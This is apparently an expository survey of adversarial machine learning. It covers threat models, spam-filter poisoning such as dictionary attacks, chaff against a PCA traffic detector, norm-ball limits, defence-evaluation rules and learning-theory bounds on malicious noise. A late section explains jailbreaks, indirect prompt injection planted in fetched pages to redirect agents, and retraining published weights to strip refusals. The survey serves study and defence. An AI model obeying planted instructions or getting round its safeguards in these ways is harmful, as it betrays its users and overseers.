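# Acceptable adversary capabilities against learned systems and their link to generalisation

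## Learned systems, generalisation and what an adversary can do to them

A learned system is a computer program that gets its decision rule from examples rather than from hand-written instructions. Spam filters, virus detectors, face recognisers and chatbots all work this way. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens when someone, called the adversary or attacker, deliberately tries to make such a system fail or behave as they want. An adversary who could rewrite all of the training examples, or the program itself, would defeat any learned system, so a claim of security has to come with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. The claim may not hold against a stronger adversary.

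### How a spam filter learns

Much of the early research used spam filters, which are still the easiest introduction to the subject. Somebody collects a few thousand old emails as training examples and labels each one as spam or as ham, the field's word for legitimate mail. A learning algorithm cannot easily work on a raw email, so the first step is to turn each message into features, which are measurable properties such as whether the word "Viagra" occurs in it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the open-source filter SpamBayes as a case study. SpamBayes has one feature for every word or similar token that could occur, and each feature records only whether the token is present.

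Training then gives every token a score, based on how often it occurred in spam and in ham. In the prediction step, SpamBayes combines the scores of a new message's tokens as if they were independent evidence, compares the result with two thresholds, and outputs "spam", "ham" or "unsure". Different scores would make a different rule, and the learner's hypothesis class is the set of all rules that training could produce.

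Designers have to decide how rich to make the hypothesis class. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table, which stores the right label for every training message but cannot label a new one. A linear rule, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, carries over to new messages but may be too simple for intricate data. Generalisation means performing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new examples suffers. Designers often guard against it by regularisation, in which training minimises the errors on the examples plus a penalty for complicated rules, weighted by a number λ.

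### Risk, and what learning theory guarantees

Suppose that all the mail a user will ever get comes from some fixed but unknown probability distribution D. The risk of a rule h is its expected loss on a message x with true label y from that distribution:

r(h) = E[ loss(h(x), y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is just the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows D. What the designer can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples:

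r̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The generalisation gap is r(h) − r̂(h). A lookup table has an empirical risk of zero but may do no better than guessing on new mail, so the gap accounts for practically all of its error.

Learning theory bounds this gap in the framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Write h\* for the rule with the lowest risk in the hypothesis class and ĥ for the rule that training actually found. The guarantee, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, state it, is

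P( |r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In words: with high probability (at least 1 − δ, over the luck of which examples the designer happened to collect), the learned rule is nearly as good (within ε) as the best rule in its class. Two conditions have to hold. There must be enough examples that risk and empirical risk lie close together for every rule in the class at once, and training must come close to minimising the empirical risk. The argument from there is short. If the two risks never differ by more than ε/2, and ĥ minimises the empirical risk, then

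r(ĥ) ≤ r̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ r̂(h\*) + ε/2 ≤ r(h\*) + ε

The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the hypothesis class, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a filter might count exclamation marks and label a message spam if it has at least t of them. A single message can get either label, depending on t. But no t labels a message with two marks spam and a message with seven ham, so the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1.

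With two features, suppose the rule can be any straight line, with spam on one side of it. Three points that are not in a row can get all eight combinations of labels, but no four points can get all sixteen. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and linear rules on k features have VC dimension k + 1. The number of examples that the guarantee requires grows roughly as (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε². A linear filter over 50,000 words therefore needs a great many emails, or some regularisation. A lookup table has infinite VC dimension, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

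### The assumption an adversary breaks

All of this assumes that the training data and the deployment data come from the same distribution D, which is called the stationarity assumption. It is optimistic even without an attacker, because people's mail changes over the years. An attacker with some control over either dataset can deliberately violate it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe the crux of the secure learning problem as analysing and strengthening learners when this assumption is violated.

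If the adversary contaminates the training data, the mathematical result still holds, but for the wrong distribution, because training finds a nearly optimal rule for a mixture of real mail and the attacker's mail. If the adversary alters the messages that reach the finished filter, the problem is that expected risk is an average. A filter with an error rate of 1 per cent can fail on every message of some odd kind, provided that kind makes up no more than 1 per cent of ordinary mail. A spammer who discovers that kind will send nothing else, and the filter's error rate on that spammer's mail will be 100 per cent. Papernot and colleagues point out that a rule could even have perfect accuracy on D and still be wrong throughout the regions to which D gives zero probability; no amount of ordinary test data would reveal those errors.

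In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) looks back on a detector he had helped to build for viruses that spread by email. In tests on six known viruses, it classified about 99 per cent of messages correctly. He could not tell from this result how well it would have done against a virus designed to evade it, and he admits that the team never considered that its training data might contain malicious messages.

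### The attacker-defender game

To reason about an opponent who reacts, Huang and colleagues describe secure learning as a game with four steps.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for corrupting the training data and a procedure A(eval) for corrupting the data that the finished rule will face.
3. The defender gathers a training set, with whatever contamination A(train) has put there, and H produces a rule f from it.
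4. The defender gathers evaluation data, with whatever contamination A(eval) has put there, and compares f(x) with the true label y for each example.

The defender commits first and the attacker responds. This order deliberately disadvantages the defender, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. When a filter retrains every week, the sequence repeats, which gives a patient attacker repeated chances to shift the filter's decision rule a little at a time.

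Huang and colleagues then sort attacks along three axes. The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the trained rule or feed it crafted inputs without affecting training. In an exploratory attack, A(train) drops out of the game. The axis of security violation classifies attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets something malicious past the filter, an availability attack causes so many errors that the filter becomes useless, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information from the filter's responses. (The Berkeley group's first version of the taxonomy, in 2006, lacked the privacy category.) The axis of specificity runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one or a few messages, to indiscriminate ones, where any error of a broad kind will do.

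The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives an example of a causative integrity attack. A spammer plans a campaign with the text "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words are present cannot tell them apart. If the filter has retrained on the innocent message by the time the campaign starts, the spam gets through. The attack is targeted if the spammer has only this advertisement to deliver, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. It is fragile because it depends on the filter retraining in time and would be much harder with a text full of strongly spam-like words.

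In a causative availability attack, the spammer instead mixes ordinary words into obvious spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block the user's real mail, so the user switches the filter off.

Influence describes what the attacker can do, while violation and specificity describe what the attacker wants and so determine which errors count in step 4. No axis covers what the attacker knows, which comes up only in the remark that the attacker may know H. Huang and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge separately.

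### Knowledge, control and the names of attacks

Distinguishing an adversary's knowledge from its control avoids confusion, because an adversary can have much of one and little of the other. Someone who eavesdrops on a whole network during training may know nearly everything about the data but be unable to change any of it. A spammer can write any message but never see the victim's inbox. Knowledge covers the learning algorithm, the features, the training data, the trained parameters and the outputs. In a white-box attack the adversary knows the model's internals, and in a black-box attack it can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Papernot and colleagues use "white box" more loosely, for any attack that uses some information about the model or its training data, so the label alone does not establish what an attacker knew.

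Control covers what the adversary can change, and it is rarely total. Huang and colleagues note that the sender of an email chooses all of its content but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and cannot control the information that mail relays add. A budget is a numerical limit on control or access, such as a share of the training data, a maximum size of change to an input, or a number of queries.

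Most recent work uses the term "poisoning" for what the Berkeley papers call causative attacks. Evasion means changing the inputs to a trained model, as when a spammer writes "V1@gra". It is the best-known exploratory attack, but some others only gather information. Nelson observes that evasion has a drawback for the spammer, because a garbled advertisement sells less.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A mail filter with a backdoor might work normally except that it accepts any message containing one peculiar phrase. An attacker could plant the backdoor by poisoning, and a dishonest supplier of the model could do so more directly. Testing on ordinary mail would not expose it, because the phrase almost never occurs there.

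Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the adversary's budget allows (later theorems restate this as a robust version of risk). Suppose a spam filter classifies 980 of 1,000 test messages correctly, and the threat model lets the spammer alter up to five words in each. If the spammer could get 300 of those 980 misclassified this way, standard accuracy is 98 per cent and robust accuracy is 68 per cent. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy as long as the adversary is also allowed to leave the message unchanged. It is also much harder to measure, because the failure of a few attacks does not show that all attacks fail.

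### Two questions from Berkeley

Two questions recur throughout the field, and both already appear in the 2006 paper. The first is how strong an adversary a designer should assume. The second is whether what lets a learner generalise also lets an adversary manipulate it.

In their list of research directions, Barreno and colleagues asked "How crucial is it to keep information secret from an adversary?" They also asked whether full knowledge makes every exploratory attack trivial, and which attacks remain possible for an adversary who knows nothing. They assumed that the algorithm is public, and doubted that hiding the training data gains much, since an adversary who understands the problem already knows part of what such data contain. Nelson's thesis warns against misjudging the adversary in either direction. Designers who assume too weak an adversary are surprised by attacks they did not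 anticipate, while those who assume an all-powerful one learn little about realistic attacks and may reject learning altogether.

The second question comes from a short passage by Barreno and colleagues on the drawbacks of defences. A learner that relies more on prior assumptions is less able to adapt to the data, but taking more from the data makes it more vulnerable. The regularisation weight λ sets the balance. This is only an argument, and they labelled their whole discussion of defences speculative.

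The argument is good but incomplete. A poisoned entry in a lookup table spoils the answer for only one message, whereas a poisoned message in SpamBayes shifts the score of every token it contains, which affects how the filter classifies future emails. The filter generalises from the attacker's message as it does from any other training message. However, regularisation makes a learner less sensitive to any single example, including poisoned ones, and also reduces overfitting. Up to a point, it can therefore improve both generalisation and resistance to manipulation. The tension described in 2006 is between fitting the data closely and resisting manipulation through the data. Further evidence is needed to determine whether good generalisation is itself a liability.

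The cleanest case is a toy model in the same paper. An anomaly detector treats everything inside a sphere of fixed radius as normal and centres the sphere on the average of its past data. It retrains only on points that it has judged normal and never throws old data away. The attacker wants to drag the sphere over a malicious target, knows everything, and supplies all new data once the attack begins. If the detector started with N clean points, moving the centre by d radii takes at least

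M ≥ N · (eᵈ − 1)

attack points. For one radius that is about 1.7 times the original data, and for three radii about 19 times. This looks like excellent security. Nelson, who had worked out the model in his master's thesis, draws attention to the bill: the accumulated data that holds the sphere in place against an attacker also holds it in place when normal behaviour honestly changes, which makes the detector considerably less useful.

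His doctoral thesis concludes that there are "inherent trade-offs" between a learner's performance on regular data and its resilience to attacks. The evidence comes mainly from two defences. One screens out training emails that do too much damage to a trial version of SpamBayes. It removed every variant he tested of an attack that stuffs messages with dictionary words, but it slightly reduced accuracy on legitimate email, requires a lot of computation, and may slow learning. The other, Antidote, replaces the statistical core of a network-traffic monitor with a version less sensitive to outliers. Under poisoning, it missed about half as many attacks as the original monitor, but it did slightly worse on clean traffic.

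Both systems showed a trade-off, but the loss on clean data was small each time, and two case studies are not enough to show that the trade-off is inherent. Someone might still find a defence without this loss. Ruling that out takes a theorem, and few were available in 2013. In *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) reported limited research on learners with provable robustness and listed formal approaches with provable guarantees among the field's priorities.

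## How limits on an adversary are chosen and justified

When researchers choose a threat model, most of them start from Kerckhoffs's principle and then disagree about how far to take it.

### The argument over secrecy

The argument for the principle is that secrets can leak. If a spam filter is secure only because nobody knows which words it counts, one leak makes it insecure, and the owner may not notice. Huang and colleagues therefore want designers to assume as little as possible about what will stay hidden. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) allow secrets but expect the designer to justify each one.

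Applied fully, the principle means assuming an adversary who knows the algorithm, the features and all the training data. Such an adversary can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack offline. Huang and colleagues warn that this assumption may be too pessimistic, and say designers should work out what a realistic adversary can know and how much that knowledge helps. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) object more strongly in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They argue that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so an experiment that gives the attacker the whole model may give an inaccurate picture of the danger.

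The two sides are largely answering different questions. Assuming full knowledge is sensible for certifying a system, because a filter that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands every less informed attacker with the same control over the data. It is a poor assumption for predicting next month's losses, because a filter's failure against a fully informed attacker doesn't show whether a spammer without inside knowledge could also defeat it.

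### What a designer might keep secret

Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only a key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) draw on this practice to set two conditions for an acceptable secret. The designer must be able to replace the secret efficiently if it leaks, and an adversary must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Most of what a learned system might hide fails at least one of these conditions.

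The learning algorithm is the least suitable thing to keep secret, because a company would struggle to invent a new one after every leak. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the adversary knows the algorithm.

Hiding the features is easier to justify, and Suciu and colleagues report that security firms often do it. A malware detector might combine well-known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. But many features are standard in their field, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to approximate specially selected features with simpler ones. An attacker may also change a hidden feature indirectly. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) argue that no effective attacker is wholly ignorant of the features. For example, if a malware detector runs each program and watches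 what it does, adding code that never executes will change nothing that the detector measures. The attacker has to find out at least what kind of features the detector uses.

Huang and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that the training data stay secret, because organisations often protect user data anyway. Even so, spammers know what spam they have sent to the filter, and anyone can find out which words are common in English email. Biggio and Roli add that an adversary can infer the kind of training data from the task, since a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

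The trained parameters are easier to replace, because the owner can retrain, but an attacker can often do without them by building a surrogate. The attacker collects data from a similar source, labels it (perhaps by querying the real system), and trains its own classifier. The attacker then crafts an attack against this classifier, which it knows fully, and tries the result on the real one. This often works because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an input that fools one model will often fool another with a different architecture and different training data.

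Randomness is the closest equivalent to a cryptographic key in a learned system. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping random numbers secret if the system draws new ones for every prediction and their distribution is public. They reject adding the same secret random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Randomness during training may also protect less than it seems to, since many random starting points may lead to the same decision rule, as Huang and colleagues observe.

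Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is now the training set, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat marks a component that the attacker has only approximated.

- Perfect knowledge: (D, X, f, w)
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)
- "Zero knowledge": (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

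Even a "zero-knowledge" attacker has approximate knowledge of everything about the system. The term can also confuse because Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know that a defence is in place. They see no justification for studying that attacker, since withstanding it is the bare minimum for any defence.

### Insertion, alteration and other limits on control

Huang and colleagues describe two models of what an adversary can do to a dataset. In the insertion model, the adversary contributes a small number of examples and can make them anything it likes. In the alteration model, it can change any or all of the existing examples, but only to a limited degree. For a clean dataset x₁, …, xₙ, the budgets are:

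- insertion: at most k new examples, with no restriction on their content
- alteration: each xᵢ becomes xᵢ′, with Σ cost(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ B

Either model can describe an attack on the training data or on the data that the finished system classifies. The right choice depends on how the data are produced. An attacker can send extra emails, but can't insert an extra five minutes into a record of network traffic and can only change how much traffic some of the existing intervals contain.

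Other limits may also apply. An outsider can usually create only malicious examples, while an insider might also tamper with benign ones. An attacker who gets an example into the training set may not control its label. Suciu and colleagues describe a malware author who supplies a program to a detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. Features may also depend on each other, so an attacker may be unable to change one without changing another. Someone who floods Twitter to change how often certain words occur also changes the number of tweets.

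When an attacker learns by querying a model, what each query returns matters as well as the number of queries, because a list of probabilities reveals more than a label alone.

Cost is the hardest limit to determine. Biggio and colleagues recount how spammers began in 2006 to put their text into images, which text filters could not read. After filter designers responded, the spammers added noise to the images, and the designers turned to classifiers based on visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues leave the cause open. The countermeasures may have helped, and so may the extra time and bandwidth that images required. A defence that works by raising the attacker's costs can stop working when bandwidth gets cheaper.

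### SpamBayes: who would mislabel an email?

Huang and colleagues used SpamBayes to show how limits on an adversary follow from the application. Their attacker mounts a causative availability attack to make the filter block legitimate mail. The attacker might be a spammer, or a business owner who wants a competitor to miss customers' orders.

The first limit is on which wrong labels the attacker can cause. SpamBayes serves individuals and small organisations, who have no reason to corrupt their own filter, so the attacker has to trick them into mislabelling messages. Huang and colleagues considered it hard to get people to mark spam as legitimate, but easier to get them to mark a strange, harmless message as spam. A scrambled message with a few spam-like elements might be enough. They therefore ruled out attacks that need spam to be labelled as legitimate, and designed messages that a user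 would probably mark as spam even though they advertise nothing.

This argument rests on an unmeasured assumption about how people behave, and it depends on who the users are. Huang and colleagues concede that it fails for web-based mail services, where many account holders may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. Nelson had tested the excluded case in his thesis, using "pseudospam" messages that the filter trained on as ham.

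The second limit comes from the features. The attacker can choose only whether a message contains each token, so no single token can have an outsized effect, but one message can contain a huge number of tokens. A few attack messages hardly change the scores of common words, which occur often in clean mail, but easily change the scores of rare words, which have little clean data behind them. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's next email, but several rare words probably will, so the attacker benefits from including them all instead of guessing which.

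That reasoning led to the dictionary attack, in which each message contains an entire word list. It fits the insertion model, and the budget is the attacker's share of the training set. If there are n clean messages and the attacker is to control a share α of the total, it must send

k = αn / (1 − α)

messages. For 10,000 clean messages and a share of 1 per cent, k is 101.

The attacker's knowledge varied separately. In a dictionary attack, an attacker who knew only the victim's language used the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. One with a better idea of which words people use in messages took 90,000 or 25,000 words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Control of as little as 1 per cent of the training messages was enough for a dictionary attack to make the filter unusable. In the focused attack, the adversary wanted to block one particular email and could guess some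 fraction of its words.

### The traffic detector: an attacker who can only add

The second case study concerns a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, on Abilene, a backbone network in the United States with 12 nodes. In each time interval, the detector records the volume of traffic on every link, which gives 54 numbers. Nobody labels these data. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the numbers vary most, and treats the space they span as normal. If P projects a measurement y onto this space, the detector raises an alarm when the part left over is too large:

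‖(I − P)y‖² > threshold

Suppose the attacker plans to send a flood of volume b along one route through the network. Let a be a vector with a 1 for each link on that route and a 0 for every other link. The flood adds b·(I − P)a to the leftover part. Reducing b would weaken the flood, so the attacker tries to reduce (I − P)a. It does this by sending varying amounts of useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is training. The chaff increases the variance in the direction a. Because PCA builds the normal space from the directions of greatest variance, that space tilts towards a, and much of the later flood looks normal.

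In this case study there are no labels to get wrong, so Huang and colleagues thought both integrity and availability attacks feasible. They instead limited traffic to the physical capacity of each link. The attacker also cannot delay or discard other people's traffic, and does not falsify the measurements that the network reports to the detector, so it can only add traffic. This is stricter than their general description of the alteration model, which lets such an attacker remove traffic too. The attacker's budget is the average increase in traffic on the links.

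Of these limits, link capacity is better justified because it is a fact about the equipment. The rule against false measurements assumes that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed until the flood. This wish gives little reason to expect honest reports from an attacker who could falsify them undetected.

Huang and colleagues again tried several levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random. A locally informed one could see the current traffic on the link where it entered the network. A globally informed one knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is impossible, but they included it to find the most damage this kind of poisoning could do. In a longer version of the attack, the detector retrained every week on data with the anomalies it had detected removed, and the attacker increased the chaff a little each week. Modest amounts of chaff hid many floods.

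### The FAIL model

By 2018 the usual labels had become too coarse for comparisons like these. Suciu and colleagues found "black-box" applied in the literature both to an attacker who knew the complete feature representation and to one who had only the raw data. They proposed describing each attacker along four dimensions, abbreviated FAIL.

- Features: which features can the attacker read, and does it know their exact values?
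- Algorithm: does it know the type of learning algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does it have, and is that enough to train a good classifier of its own?
- Leverage: which features can it modify, and what side effects would the changes have?

The first three describe what the attacker knows, and leverage describes what it can change. Because the model separates knowledge from control, it can represent an attacker who knows every feature but can change only a few. The features the attacker cannot change may then cancel out the effect of those it can. If so, the attacker needs more poisoned examples or has to alter more of the features it can change.

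Suciu and colleagues list further constraints separately. The attacker's budget limits the number of poisoned examples or queries. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion also has to limit the damage to the classifier's overall performance, which they measure as

performance after poisoning / performance before poisoning

The owner of a more accurate classifier will notice a smaller drop in accuracy. The FAIL model makes hidden assumptions about the attacker explicit, though it does not establish which attacker is realistic. These assumptions matter, since an existing evasion attack became less effective when Suciu and colleagues weakened the attacker along the model's dimensions.

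### How the norm ball became the usual limit for images

Research on image classifiers settled on a much simpler limit. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) had shown that a tiny change to a correctly classified image, typically invisible to a human, could make a neural network misclassify it. Later papers turned this observation into a rule. The attacker receives an image x from the test data and may replace it with any x′ for which

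‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The images that satisfy this form a norm ball of radius ε around x. The value of p determines how to measure the change. With p = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change. With p = 2, the limit applies to the ordinary straight-line distance. With p = 0, it applies to the number of pixels that change, by however much. The robust version of risk averages the worst loss in each ball:

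E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y) ]

The norm ball is an alteration model with a separate budget for each example. It is popular because a small enough change leaves the true label the same, so researchers can test millions of altered images without asking anyone what they show. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences followed its rules, often without stating them.

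Their complaint is that the rules describe hardly any real attacker. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- an indistinguishable change to a given input
- any change to a given input that preserves its content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input that carries a certain content or function
- any input at all

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product to illustrate each case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to preserve the content, but can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers do not mind. Someone a face recogniser would turn away at an entrance can wear any disguise that does not alarm the guards. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and a malware author needs a program that works, but neither has to stay close to an existing message or program. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.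 They found no compelling example of an attacker whose changes had to be indistinguishable, although some attackers would benefit from subtlety.

The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down.

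They also doubt that the norm ball captures what humans notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change in any of these norms. Images at the same distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously damaged, so no choice of ε will fix the problem.

Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who is also one of the critics, concede most of this. They call the norm-ball threat model highly limited and agree that robustness within the ball does not imply robustness against realistic attackers. They defend it as a minimum because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too.

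This reply is strong only for applications where the real attacker can make every change in the ball, plus others. Someone who uploads an image file to a website can set every pixel, so they could cause any failure inside the ball. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot control individual pixels in the car's camera, and a malware author cannot flip a feature if doing so breaks the program. In those cases the ball contains attacks that nobody can carry out, so failing the test proves less. Gilmer and colleagues also question whether passing the test is worthwhile if the more robust stop-sign classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

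The norm ball is better justified for two purposes outside security, neither of which requires a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, whereas a search for the worst case might find that failure. They also see adversarial tests as a measure of how far machine perception still is from human perception.

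### Rules for testing a claim

Carlini and colleagues want researchers to state precisely whatever limit they choose, because without a threat model no one can refute the claim that a defence works. Critics must also keep to that limit. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes of up to 1.5 in the 2-norm, an attack that uses a different norm may be interesting, but it does not break the defence.

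A defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Attacks that worked on older defences are not enough, because many of them use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the errors, so the model looks robust even though other attacks could still find them.

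A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do better than one who can only submit queries. Gilmer and colleagues call a violation of this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the stronger attack got stuck.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every image, so the true figure is zero.

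They also recommend plotting the attack's success against its budget. Biggio and Roli suggest a similar plot, which they call a security evaluation curve. Such a curve can show that one classifier is more accurate than another without an attack but less accurate under a strong one. The designer also does not have to defend a single value of ε, since readers can look up the result at the budget they find plausible.

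Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and published results support this. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 more, all from leading conferences. The designers of those 13 had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them. A designer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, even if they tried in good faith and followed evaluation guidelines.

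### Official taxonomies and language models

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list six capabilities for attacks on systems that make predictions in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, the March 2025 edition of the reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker may control training data, test data, the model's parameters or the source code, and may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who cannot choose the labels of their poisoned examples. They also classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, as white-box, black-box or intermediate "gray-box". They call black-box attacks the most practical, and say white-box attacks are analysed mainly to test a system against the worst case.

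For generative systems, which include large language models, the four listed capabilities include control of training data, query access and control of the model. Training data can be surprisingly easy to control because developers collect text and images from across the internet, sometimes using published lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Query access lets an attacker send prompts, for example a "jailbreak" that gets round the model's restrictions. Control of the model lets an attacker change its parameters, which is possible when the developer has published them or offers customers a fine-tuning service.

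The remaining capability, resource control, has no close counterpart in the spam and image research. Many applications fetch documents or web pages while they run and add them to the model's input. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker who can edit one of those pages can plant instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker may never have interacted with the model directly, and the user who triggers the attack may be innocent. The risk is greater for agents, which let a language model take actions such as browsing the web or running commands, because the planted text can redirect those actions.

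Developers of language models therefore set some of the adversary's limits themselves. If they host the model, they can decide whether users see only its text or also its token probabilities. If they publish the parameters, everyone has white-box access and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A norm ball is of little use for limiting jailbreaks, because the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. This attacker belongs in the looser categories of Gilmer and colleagues, with the spammer and the phone thief.

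Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy leaves out skill and effort, and it doesn't quantify any of the four capabilities. They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. A developer who uses the taxonomy to claim that a chatbot withstands attackers with query access still has to say how many queries the attackers made and how skilled they were.

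## Theorems on adversaries who control part of the training data

Learning theorists suppose that an adversary corrupts a share η of the training examples, and calculate exactly the lowest error rate that any learner could guarantee. Most also assume that the adversary knows the learning algorithm, the true rule and the distribution of the data, and has unlimited computing power. This is the most extreme form of Kerckhoffs's principle, so the guarantees also hold against less informed attackers, but the impossibility results may not.

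### Malicious noise

Leslie Valiant, who founded the PAC framework, added an adversary to it in 1985. Each time the learner requests a training example, it gets a clean one with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the adversary supplies any example, with any label. The adversary can base its choice on everything the learner has seen so far, but the requests it answers are selected at random. This model is usually called malicious noise.

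Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much of it a learner can tolerate. Suppose the owner of a spam filter wants an error rate below ε. Take two rules that agree about all mail except one newsletter, which makes up a share ε of the mail. Rule A classifies the newsletter as ham and rule B as spam. If A is correct, clean copies labelled "ham" arrive at a rate of (1 − η)·ε, and the adversary uses every turn to supply a copy labelled "spam", at a rate of η. If B is correct, the adversary does the reverse. The learner sees exactly the same mixture in both cases when

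(1 − η)·ε = η, that is, η = ε / (1 + ε)

More data will not help, because both cases produce the same data. Whichever label the filter settles on for the newsletter, it is wrong in one of the two cases, on a share ε of the mail. For a target error of 10 per cent, the noise therefore has to stay below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent. An adversary with a larger share can simply behave honestly some of the time. (Kearns and Li draw spam and ham separately and need four messages for the proof, but the arithmetic is the same.)

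Malicious noise in a share η of the training data can force an error of η/(1 − η) for practically every hypothesis class, however much data and computing time the learner has. Random label errors do far less harm. If labels flip at random at a rate below one half, the correct label stays in the majority for every message, and Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that fast algorithms can learn some classes at any such rate.

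A learner can reduce its error by tossing a coin. A filter that classifies the newsletter as spam half of the time misclassifies only ε/2 of the mail, whether or not the newsletter is spam. The limit does not hold for randomised rules, although Kearns and Li remark that their results do. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that the best randomised rules achieve exactly half the old limit, ½·η/(1 − η), which settles a question open since 1999. At 10 per cent noise, that is an error of 5.6 per cent instead of 11.1.

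The VC dimension d does not appear in any of these limits, though it does affect how much data the learner needs to get near them. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* considers the obvious strategy of picking the rule with the fewest training errors. When the noise is close to the limit, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* puts the number of examples this strategy needs at no less than

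d·ε / Δ², where Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η

For a target error of 10 per cent and 8 per cent noise, that comes to about 8,400 examples for d = 10 and 84,000 for d = 100.

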